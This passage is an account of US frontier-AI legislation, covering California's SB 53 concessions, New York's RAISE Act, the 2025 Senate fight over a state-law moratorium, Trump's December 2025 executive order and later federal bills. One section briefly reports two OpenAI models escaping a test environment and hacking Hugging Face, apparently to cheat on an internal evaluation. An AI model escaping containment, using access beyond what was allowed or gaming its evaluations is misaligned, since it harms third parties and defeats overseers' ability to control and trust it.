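The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed changes that lawmakers had made to SB 53 "to address opposition concerns", most of them in amendments of September 5, 2025. Lawmakers removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They took contractors out of the whistleblower rules and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. They also raised the revenue threshold, which had been $100 million. Removing the audits went against the advice of the working group, which had endorsed checking companies' claims as well as trusting them.

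These concessions did not win over the trade groups. The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet now complained that a revenue threshold exempted small developers of dangerous models, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. The working group had warned against thresholds based on company size for the same reason. But investors had spent 2024 demanding that lawmakers spare startups, and no threshold could satisfy both complaints. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 for overlooking small models, but SB 53, which he signed, exempts their developers from more requirements than SB 1047 would have.

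Wiener left SB 1047's ban on dangerous releases, its shutdown requirement and its standard of reasonable care out of SB 53 from the start. He needed the signature of a governor who had rejected them a year before, and the working group had given him little support for reviving them. The 2024 campaign therefore probably shaped the new bill before its opponents had written any letters about it. Dropping the $100 million cost condition, however, removed a weakness of SB 1047, which could have covered fewer models as computing prices fell.

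New York's RAISE Act lost its ban on dangerous releases and nine-tenths of its maximum fines between the legislature's vote and the governor's signature. In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews attributes the changes to the tension between pressure from the technology industry and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. Hochul also had an administrative reason to copy California's law, because companies operating in both states could then use the same definitions and much of the same paperwork. But the text she copied already contained the concessions that opponents had won in Sacramento, so they benefited from those concessions again in New York.

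In both states the important bargaining took place out of public view, and the recorded votes show little of it. SB 53 passed the Assembly by 59 votes to 7 and got its final approval in the Senate by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. SB 1047, the stronger bill, had received 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. SB 53 therefore had more support in the Assembly but about the same in the Senate.

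### The laws in late 2026

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Anthropic was the first major developer to publish a compliance plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models, apparently to find information that would let them cheat on an internal evaluation. SB 53 did not cover the attack, according to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026), because the law makes a loss of control reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. Wiener called the attack's exclusion a mistake.

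OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stricter cybersecurity requirements. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said that such rules might be necessary but could also protect OpenAI from smaller rivals. A year earlier, OpenAI had warned Newsom about compliance costs for young companies. Its change of position weakens the claim that frontier developers could not cope with stronger duties, though OpenAI changed its position only after paying for many of the safeguards itself.

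In September, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of possibly violating SB 53 by releasing new models without the risk assessments it had promised to publish (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI is a public nuisance, a claim that does not depend on SB 53's narrow list of incidents.

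Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing on September 9, 2026. SB 813 tells the Government Operations Agency to set criteria for independent organizations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a registry of auditors by January 2029. After that date, unregistered auditors may not carry out the audits the law covers, which check whether a company's internal controls meet state law. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both bills, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them, objecting to a separate regime for California. Neither law restores the mandatory audits that lawmakers cut from SB 53.

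New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless federal action stops it. By October 2026 Illinois had also enacted a frontier-model law covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

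## The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate struck out in July 2025

In May 2025, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act were still pending, House Republicans added a clause on state AI laws to President Trump's main tax and spending bill. The clause would have barred states for ten years from enforcing almost any law aimed at AI. The House passed the bill with the clause included. The White House and Republican leaders in both chambers at first supported the clause, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

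### What the House text would have done

Section 43201(c) of the House bill would have barred state and local governments from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". The last term covered any software that uses machine learning, statistics or data analysis to produce a score, classification or recommendation that materially influences a human decision. It therefore included tools for screening job applicants as well as chatbots. The ban would have applied to existing laws too. The Markup cited a count by Stanford researchers of 131 AI laws that 43 states had enacted since 2016, and reported that the ban threatened 20 laws in California.

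The moratorium had exceptions, which *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) describes from a supporter's perspective. States could have kept laws that made AI easier to deploy, and they could have applied general laws to AI if those laws treated comparable software the same way. For example, a state could still have prosecuted fraud committed with a chatbot. But it could not have required safety plans only from developers of large AI models, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act would almost certainly have been unenforceable, and Congress would not have replaced them with federal rules.

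### Fitting the ban into a budget bill

Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass tax and spending bills by a simple majority, without the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. Republicans held 53 seats, so the moratorium could become law as part of such a bill even though it might never have won the seven Democratic votes it would otherwise have needed.

The moratorium's difficulty was the Byrd rule, which bars reconciliation bills from including provisions that have no effect on the federal budget or only an incidental one. A ban on enforcing state laws appeared to be an obvious violation. Fortune (2025) reported that Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican who supported the idea, told reporters in May that he was unsure it could get through Senate procedure.

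Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban on June 5 as a condition on federal money. His text added $500 million for AI infrastructure to a program that helps states extend broadband to underserved areas, and offered the new money to states that paused their AI rules for ten years. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, approved this version on June 21, which surprised lobbyists on both sides. Five days later she reopened the question, and Cruz's committee had to revise the text again before she accepted it.

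She was concerned about how much money was at stake. The broadband program already had $42.5 billion, and an earlier draft might have let the Commerce Department take back a state's share of that larger sum even if the state never asked for new funds. Cruz insisted that the program was voluntary. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* reported that under the revised text, a state risked its existing share only if it accepted some of the new money. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposed the ban, agreed that the revision resolved nearly all its concerns on this point but still found some of the wording ambiguous.

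Split evenly, $500 million would have given each state $10 million, which California could easily have turned down. Poorer and more rural states would have found it harder to refuse. Montana and New York were due similar amounts from the broadband program as a whole, but Obsolete calculated that Montana's share equaled 22 percent of its state budget, while New York's equaled 0.3 percent. The Senate text might therefore have left California and New York free to regulate frontier models while binding Republican states that had shown little interest in regulating them.

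### Who wanted it

The idea for the moratorium came from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that Google and Amazon help to fund. He proposed a "learning period moratorium" in a blog post in May 2024, when SB 1047 was before the California legislature. In April 2025 he put the same idea to a working group of the House Energy and Commerce Committee in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Thierer, 2025). The committee approved the moratorium clause in mid-May.

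SB 1047 was probably a large part of the motive for the moratorium. A Lawfare article that argued for preemption listed safety rules for frontier models as one of two especially harmful kinds of state bill. It used SB 1047 as the example and argued that a California law would in practice govern AI development across the country.

Several companies had asked for preemption earlier in 2025, when the Trump administration invited comments on its AI policy. OpenAI wanted preemption with a voluntary national framework, and Google wanted a single framework for frontier models. Andreessen Horowitz asked Congress to override state restrictions on developing models. TechNet, a trade group whose members include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic, suggested a moratorium, but only on state laws about frontier model development and only until national standards existed. The House clause went further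 than most of these requests. Even Representative Jay Obernolte of California, one of the clause's main supporters, had said in February that Congress could not "preempt something with nothing".

Obsolete's anonymous sources disagree about how the clause came to be so broad. A technology lobbyist called it a "fluke" that came from Andreessen Horowitz, whose people were less experienced in Washington and asked for everything they wanted. The lobbyist said the larger companies wanted the same thing but feared looking greedy. A consultant to the ban's opponents described a coordinated effort by technology companies that got further than they had expected. Both sources had reasons to shape the story, but the companies' written requests fit the lobbyist's version somewhat better.

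After the House passed the clause, the large technology companies largely left public lobbying for it to groups such as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and INCOMPAS, a technology and telecoms association, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws*. Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta also pressed senators directly, the Financial Times reported in a story summarized in PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules*. American Edge, a group to which Meta had given tens of millions of dollars, said it was spending at least $1 million on advertisements supporting the clause.

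Support for the moratorium extended well beyond the technology industry. *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, published by Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee, included endorsements from manufacturers, retailers, Americans for Prosperity and the Club for Growth. One Democratic governor, Jared Polis of Colorado, also supported it. But the AI industry was divided. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in the New York Times that he sympathized with the wish for simpler rules but found the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument".

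### The patchwork argument

Supporters of the moratorium argued that without it, a company selling software nationwide would have to follow up to fifty sets of rules, and that startups could least afford the lawyers. Thierer predicted the "Mother of All Regulatory Patchworks" in *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*, when more than 1,000 AI measures were pending. Frazier and Thierer wrote that a developer might manage the reports and audits in either the RAISE Act or a similar Illinois bill, but that the costs would add up as more states passed such laws.

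The figure of 1,000 bills was accurate but was a poor measure of how much regulation was coming. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, reviewed the bills during the Senate debate for *Mythbusting the supposed “1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation”*. He judged that about 40 percent were not really about AI and that about 90 percent of the rest placed no specific requirements on developers, which would leave about 60 of the 1,000. Adler thought that at most about 40 mattered for frontier AI in a given year, and that most of those would fail.

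Other counts support the same conclusion, though they differ considerably in what they include. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* covers anything related to AI, including study committees and self-driving cars. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) includes only bills that could affect how companies develop or use AI. *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025), written for a consumer group that opposed the moratorium, draws on a broad database at Vanderbilt University and a narrow tracker from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP).

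| Count | Bills in 2025 | Became law |
|---|---|---|
| MultiState, full year | 1,208 | 144 |
| Vanderbilt database, to August, in Winters and Weiland | 1,065 | 219 |
| Gluck and colleagues, to October | 210 | About 9% |
| IAPP tracker, to July, in Winters and Weiland | 56 | 6 |

Of the 144 new laws in MultiState's count, 67 dealt with deepfakes, 22 placed duties only on government bodies, and 27 imposed no duties at all. The other 28 set specific requirements for private developers or users of AI, and most of those covered a single trade or purpose, such as health insurance or companion chatbots. Only SB 53 and the RAISE Act set safety rules for frontier models, and no state had such a law in force when the Senate voted. Gluck and colleagues put bills on frontier and foundation models at 2.9 percent of those they tracked.

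Dean Ball, on the other side of the debate, reached a similar figure. He had opposed SB 1047 and later worked on AI policy in the Trump White House. In Hyperdimensional's *What's up with the States?*, he wrote that only several dozen of the 1,000 bills really regulated anything. He also pointed out that by early 2025 legislators in nearly 20 states had introduced bills modeled on Colorado's broad 2024 law against discrimination by automated systems, which was a better reason for concern than the total number of bills. If most of them had passed, companies in many industries would have faced overlapping duties to assess and document their software. None became law, and Virginia's governor vetoed the one that came closest. Colorado postponed its own law, which helps explain why Polis wanted Congress to step in.

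Ball's other example was an Illinois law that reserves therapy for licensed professionals. He read it as forbidding a chatbot to help a user who says they feel lonely and asks to be cheered up, and he doubted that any developer could comply. The number of bills therefore doesn't show how much trouble they cause, because a few badly drafted laws can cause more than hundreds of harmless ones.

Obsolete publicly asked supporters of the moratorium to name two AI laws that required incompatible things. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian group, replied that state bills contained 57 definitions of AI, but he gave no example in which obeying one state's law meant breaking another's. Companies can usually handle laws that merely differ by following the strictest. This did not reassure people who disliked California's influence, since the strictest law was likely to be Californian.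 But they were objecting to one state's power over the national market, and the number of bills across fifty states had little bearing on that.

The two sides also disputed the precedents. Obsolete maintained that Congress had almost never overridden state laws without adopting federal rules to replace them. Frazier and Thierer cited the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from taxing internet access and created no federal tax to replace theirs. That is a fair counterexample, but the act was much narrower than the moratorium. Their other examples were industries such as aviation, where a federal regulator kept supervising safety after Congress removed the states' power over fares and routes.

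### The coalition for state authority

The House passed the whole bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214 (Sullivan, 2025, *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause*). The AI clause was in a section on modernizing federal computer systems, and the public had heard little about it. Over the next six weeks, it became one of the better-known parts of the bill.

State officials had the most to lose, because the ban would have taken away powers they already used. Forty attorneys general from both parties, 17 Republican governors, and legislators from all 50 states objected, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who had been Trump's press secretary in his first term, organized the governors' letter. The governors' opposition made it hard to present the fight as Republicans against California. Winters and Weiland later calculated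 that 62 percent of the AI bills signed in 2025 came from states Trump had won, although the two frontier laws did not.

Outside government, the Teamsters, the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals opposed the moratorium. So did the Heritage Foundation, the conservative think tank behind Project 2025, and more than 140 groups brought together by the progressive organization Demand Progress. Parents whose children had died after being harmed online appealed to lawmakers in person or by letter. Groups worried about catastrophic risk also opposed it, including the Future of Life Institute, which had backed SB 1047.

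Opposition from populist Republicans mattered most, because Senate Democrats could not remove the clause alone. On the podcast of Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, Josh Hawley of Missouri promised to get it out of the bill. News broke on June 26 that Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had written to the majority leader, John Thune, asking him to drop it. Hawley and Rand Paul reportedly signed the letter too. In the House, Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia threatened to vote against the entire bill if it came back with the clause. Republican leaders had to take her threat seriously because the House had passed the bill by a single vote.

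If all 47 Democrats voted to strike the clause, its opponents would still need four Republicans, because three would produce a tie and an amendment fails on a tie.

### Cruz and Blackburn's compromise

Cruz tried to win Blackburn over, and on June 29 they agreed on a new text that cut the pause from ten years to five and listed kinds of law that states could keep enforcing, including those on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety, and a person's name, image, voice or likeness. The last exemption was meant to protect Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which the country music industry had promoted to stop AI systems from copying singers' voices.

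However, the exemption let the listed laws apply to AI only "without undue or disproportionate burden". Arnold and Bullock (2025) pointed out in *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary published that night for the Institute for Law & AI, that the ELVIS Act falls almost entirely on AI companies. A court could well find that burden disproportionate, which would leave the law Blackburn most wanted to save unprotected. Even if a court disagreed, companies could sue first and force the state to defend itself. Chilson thought instead that the longer list made these laws safer, as Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reported. Whoever was right, Blackburn had reason to reject a text that might expose her own state's law to years of litigation.

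Opposition to the deal grew through Monday. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, said it would give AI and social media companies a new shield against lawsuits. Mike Davis, a conservative activist, went on Bannon's show and urged viewers to call their senators about what he called "AI amnesty". AP's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban on state AI laws* reports Davis's account that he also texted Trump and advised him to stay neutral. Davis said that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick were pressing the president to support the clause. Cruz told the Senate that Trump had called the deal "a terrific agreement", but Trump did not publicly campaign for it.

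Late that night, less than a day and a half after making the deal, Blackburn abandoned it and joined Cantwell in sponsoring an amendment to delete the clause. *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes her statement that the clause could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She wanted Congress to pass laws on children's safety and online privacy before it stopped the states from acting.

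### Why 99 to 1 overstates the opposition

The Senate voted at about 4:30 in the morning, near the end of a 27-hour amendment session. Cruz had first hoped to keep the clause with his remaining votes. A reporter quoted in *AI moratorium stripped from BBB*, a post by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, counted three likely Republican defectors on Monday night, one too few to remove it. When it became clear that there were more, Cruz withdrew the compromise, urged colleagues to remove the clause, and voted to remove it himself. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against removal, which Mowshowitz attributes to a policy of opposing every amendment.

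By then a vote to keep the clause would have achieved nothing, and an opponent could have used it in a campaign advertisement, so even senators who had favored the moratorium the day before had good reason to join the majority. The number of firm opponents can be estimated from senators' earlier positions. Blackburn, Hawley, Paul and Susan Collins of Maine had publicly committed themselves against it, and Kevin Cramer and Rick Scott had expressed doubts. With a united Democratic caucus, that makes between 51 and 53 votes against the moratorium. Cruz maintained that the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stood by it, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. It might well have passed, though probably not easily.

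Opponents had feared that Thune would restore the clause in a final package of changes, which the majority usually passes on a party-line vote. That would have been hard to do after 99 senators had voted to delete it. The Senate then passed the rest of the bill by 51 to 50, and Trump signed it on July 4.

### Public pressure and what senators worried about

Davis and Bannon's allies credited their audience with changing Blackburn's mind. Davis's appeal and her reversal came within hours of each other, which fits that claim, but activists tend to claim victories, and she had other reasons to back out. The AP reported the appeal for calls but not how many people made them. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America said the outcome proved that "everyday people" could defeat corporate overreach, but governors, attorneys general, think tanks and the staff of advocacy groups did most of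 the visible work. The Teamsters and the evangelical association speak for millions of members, but few of those members may have known about the clause. More ordinary people probably took part than in the campaign against SB 1047, though far fewer than in the campaign against the seatbelt interlock.

Catastrophic risk had little to do with the moratorium's defeat. Cantwell spoke of robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars, Paul objected to federal overreach, and Hawley disliked giving large technology companies special treatment. Greene warned of "skynet", the murderous computer network in the Terminator films, and said nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years, but she tied this to states' rights. Thierer himself thought hostility to Big Tech had decided the outcome. Mowshowitz, who worries about catastrophe and welcomed the defeat, concluded that it had essentially nothing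 to do with the dangers that concern him most.

Cruz exempted laws on children and on artists' voices but not safety rules for frontier models, which is good evidence of which concessions he thought he had to make. If Blackburn had kept to the deal, any state that took the money would have had to give up such safety rules until 2030. People who were mainly defending country singers, children and the powers of governors therefore helped protect SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

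The attempt may also have lost the industry some allies. The consultant who spoke to Obsolete thought the moratorium had made it awkward for Democrats in Congress to oppose state bills, as some had opposed SB 1047. It did not deter New York's legislature, which passed the RAISE Act in June while the Senate was still debating. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised to keep working on preemption, and in December 2025 Trump pursued it by executive order.

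## The second attempt at federal preemption: the December 2025 executive order and the bills that followed

Republican leaders returned to preemption less than five months after the Senate's 99-to-1 vote. In November 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said they might add it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the bill that sets defense policy. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, so members often attach measures that could not pass alone. The Byrd rule does not apply to the defense bill, but the bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so at least seven Democrats would have had to support it.

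On November 18 Trump urged Congress to put a single federal AI standard in the defense bill or pass one separately. Much of the summer's coalition objected again, including three dozen attorneys general, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida and Senator Hawley. In early December Scalise conceded that the defense bill was not the best place for the measure, and the text that negotiators released on December 7 left it out. Culpepper would expect business to do well in this kind of closed bargaining, but the measure failed, probably in part because the plan became public weeks before the negotiators finished.

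A draft White House executive order against state AI laws leaked on November 19, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Draft Executive Order Would Tie Non-Deployment Funding to State AI Regulation* (2025). Trump signed a very similar version on December 11.

### What Trump ordered

In *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), Trump justified the order by arguing that startups struggle to follow fifty sets of rules, that some states force "ideological bias" into AI models, and that some regulate beyond their own borders. The only state law he singled out was Colorado's, on discrimination by automated systems. He wanted Congress to adopt a "minimally burdensome national standard" and gave officials several tasks in the meantime.

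| Who | Task | Deadline | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | Create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws | January 10, 2026 | Created in January; the Justice Department joined a suit against Colorado in April |
| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | Missed the deadline |
| Commerce Department | Deny leftover broadband money to states on the list | March 11, 2026 | States still awaiting guidance at the end of September |
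| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when federal consumer law overrides state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | Proposed statement in July |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Consider a national disclosure standard that overrides state ones | 90 days after the list | Could not be due until the list appeared |
| White House advisers | Recommend a preemption law to Congress | None | Four pages in March |

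The advisers could not propose overriding state laws on child safety, most data center matters, or how state governments buy and use AI. These exceptions applied only to their recommendation, so the attorney general could still sue over a child safety law.

The leaked draft criticized SB 53 by name and dismissed the danger of catastrophe as a "purely speculative suspicion", according to *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025). The version Trump signed omitted both passages and added the child safety exception. Bullock thought these changes made federal action against SB 53 probable rather than virtually certain.

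### Why an executive order cannot override state law

Under the Constitution, a statute passed by Congress overrides conflicting state law, as does a regulation that an agency makes with power Congress has given it. An executive order directs federal officials and does not bind the states. Trump's order did not purport to cancel any state law, although some headlines suggested it had. His officials had to show that some existing federal law already overrode the state rules, or use federal money to make states give them up.

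One possible argument, which Andreessen Horowitz had set out in September 2025, was that state AI laws unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts infer from this that states may not interfere with that trade too much, even where Congress has passed no law. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a state law generally survives unless it deliberately favors local businesses over out-of-state ones. SB 53 does not favor local businesses, since it applies to OpenAI in San Francisco just as it would to a developer in Texas.

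Supporters of the argument prefer an older case, *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which allows courts to strike down even an evenhanded law if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. But that case concerned a rule that cantaloupes grown in Arizona had to be packed there, and the Court explicitly distinguished the rule from safety legislation. Bullock reasonably considered it unlikely that the government could defeat the RAISE Act this way. It would have to persuade a judge that safety plans do too little good to justify their burden on commerce, when New York's legislature had decided the opposite.

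The FCC had even less legal authority to rely on. Congress gave it authority over telecommunications services, and an AI model is not one. Bullock quotes Lawrence Spiwak, a strong supporter of preemption, who called the attempt to stretch the FCC's powers this far "a Quixotic exercise in futility".

### The lawsuits

The Justice Department's first case relied on equal protection and did not test the commerce argument. Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado on April 9, 2026, and the department moved to join the suit on April 24, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended differences in how their systems treated people of different races and sexes, while allowing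 some discrimination intended to promote diversity.

Three days later a federal magistrate judge suspended enforcement of the law by approving an agreement between xAI and Colorado's attorney general. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026), a law firm's account, describes this as a court blocking the law, although both sides had agreed to it. The constitutional questions remained undecided. On May 14 Colorado replaced the law with a much narrower one, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Companies no longer have to assess their systems for discrimination or take steps to prevent it. They must still tell people when an automated system is used to make an important decision about them, explain an unfavorable result and offer a human review.

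The administration got most of what it wanted in Colorado, but probably only partly because of the lawsuit. Colorado had already postponed the law once, and the replacement followed recommendations from a group that Governor Polis had convened in the fall of 2025. Polis had wanted relief from the law before Trump signed the executive order.

Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported that in August the Justice Department supported xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of people. The department filed a statement of interest, which gives the court the government's opinion without making the government a party. The case shows how limited the child safety exception was, since such a ban is close to what many voters would call protecting children. Neither case concerned a frontier safety law.

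By November the department had also created a new task force to coordinate its own criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026).

### The broadband money

Trump's funding threat was potentially more effective than the lawsuits, because a state might give up a law without a court ruling on it. About $21 billion was left over after the administration restructured the federal broadband program in June 2025. Trump wanted states with onerous AI laws to lose their share of it, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Under Cruz's final text for the moratorium, states would have risked broadband money only if they accepted new funds, but now they could lose money Congress had already provided.

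McGrail (2026) argued in *The AI Preemption Executive Order's BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles* that the program's statute does not allow this. Congress divided the money by a formula based on how many places lacked service, and money a state does not use must go to other states by the same formula. The Commerce Department may check whether a state's spending plan serves the program's purposes, but the statute never mentions AI. The administration reasoned that AI applications increase demand for fast networks, so rules on AI threaten the value of those networks. McGrail replied that the same reasoning would let the department punish states for strict cryptocurrency rules.

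McGrail works for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored SB 1047, and so had a stake in the dispute. Bullock was more cautious, giving the states "at least a decent chance". In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island supported the states' position in a similar case, ruling that the Transportation Department could not require grant recipients to help enforce immigration law. Under the broadband statute, however, judges must uphold the Commerce Department's decisions unless they involve corruption, fraud or similar misconduct.

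States would also have trouble arguing that the sums are large enough to coerce them. The Supreme Court has found that a threat to more than 10 percent of a state's budget was coercive. West Virginia, one of the most exposed states, faced a one-time loss of roughly $570 million, or about 2.8 percent of its $20.4 billion budget. That is still a lot of money to risk over an AI bill, and even a state that expected to win in court might have to wait years for its share.

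The department postponed its guidance shortly before the March deadline, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). On September 3 it assigned some of the $21 billion to homes and businesses that still lacked service. It would decide on other uses once it knew what that service would cost, according to Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026). The steps for the new round can take up to 277 days, or into June 2027. States were still waiting at the end of September, according to Keith's *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026). The delay made the threat less credible but left states without a decision to challenge.

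### The FTC and pressure on state legislators

Trump's theory for the FTC was that some states require AI models to alter truthful answers, and that this deceives customers in violation of the federal ban on deceptive business practices. The theory fits Colorado's original law badly, because that law covered only discrimination that was already unlawful and none of its provisions required a false answer. According to Bullock, the FTC appears never to have used its power over deceptive practices to override a state civil rights or consumer protection law.

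In July, the FTC (2026) nevertheless proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Colorado had replaced that law two months earlier. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital rights group, objected that the FTC cannot override state laws that Congress has left in place, and that the proposal would unconstitutionally make the agency a judge of which AI answers are accurate. A policy statement generally cannot override state law, though a company could cite it in a lawsuit.

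Informal pressure may have mattered more. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reports that White House officials called legislators in Republican states to get AI bills changed. Those states were also the most likely to need the broadband money and to want to avoid a fight with Trump. California and New York, whose frontier laws had done most to provoke the preemption campaign, could more easily ignore him.

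### Federal rules in exchange for preemption

The White House sent Congress its recommendation in March 2026, but it was closer to a list of priorities than a bill. Members of Congress were drafting their own frameworks. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft fit Obernolte's earlier view that Congress could not preempt state AI laws without putting federal rules in their place.

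The bipartisan draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cites a document in which Trahan's office said the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". State attorneys general could have enforced the federal standards replacing those laws.

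Those standards came largely from SB 53, including the revenue threshold, the published safety frameworks and a nearly identical definition of catastrophic risk. But the penalties were heavier, at up to $1 million a day rather than per violation. Developers would also have faced audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Opponents of SB 53 had persuaded California to drop audits. Scott Peters, one of the draft's Democratic backers, had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047.

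Safety groups still opposed the draft. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the existing minimum into a maximum. His group had already begun advertising against preemption in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought its duties were too weak to justify the loss of state power. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, Tech Times reported.

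The line between development and use was also unclear. If a state forbade companion chatbots to encourage self-harm, the rule would nominally govern use, but a developer might have to train its model differently to comply. Courts would have had to decide whether such laws regulated development or use.

Obernolte and Trahan followed the draft with the FRONTIER Act in July. That month, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, and a bipartisan group responded with a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of catastrophic harm, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, and several AI company leaders were calling for a slowdown (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*).

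In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a stricter bill, which would override state AI laws but also require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government would be able to block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. This account comes from *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relies on a Reuters report that cited two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. The senators had not published a text and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests and how much power the government would have.

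Cruz's involvement was a considerable change from 2025, when he tried to stop states from regulating AI and proposed no safety rules to replace theirs. Now he was discussing a power to stop releases in advance, which went further than SB 1047, a bill that would have required the state to get a court order.

On September 24 a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress to regulate AI development immediately, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026). State officials could want federal rules without agreeing to give up their own. Two proposals in November would set a federal minimum and keep stronger state laws. One came from Trahan, and the other from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican.

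| Proposal | What states would lose | Federal rules |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Nearly all laws aimed at AI, for ten years | None |
| Obernolte and Trahan draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing models, for three years | Safety frameworks, audits, daily fines |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws; exact scope unpublished | Duty of care, power to block unsafe models |
| Trahan; Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy, November 2026 | No stronger laws | A federal minimum |

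### One national standard or state authority

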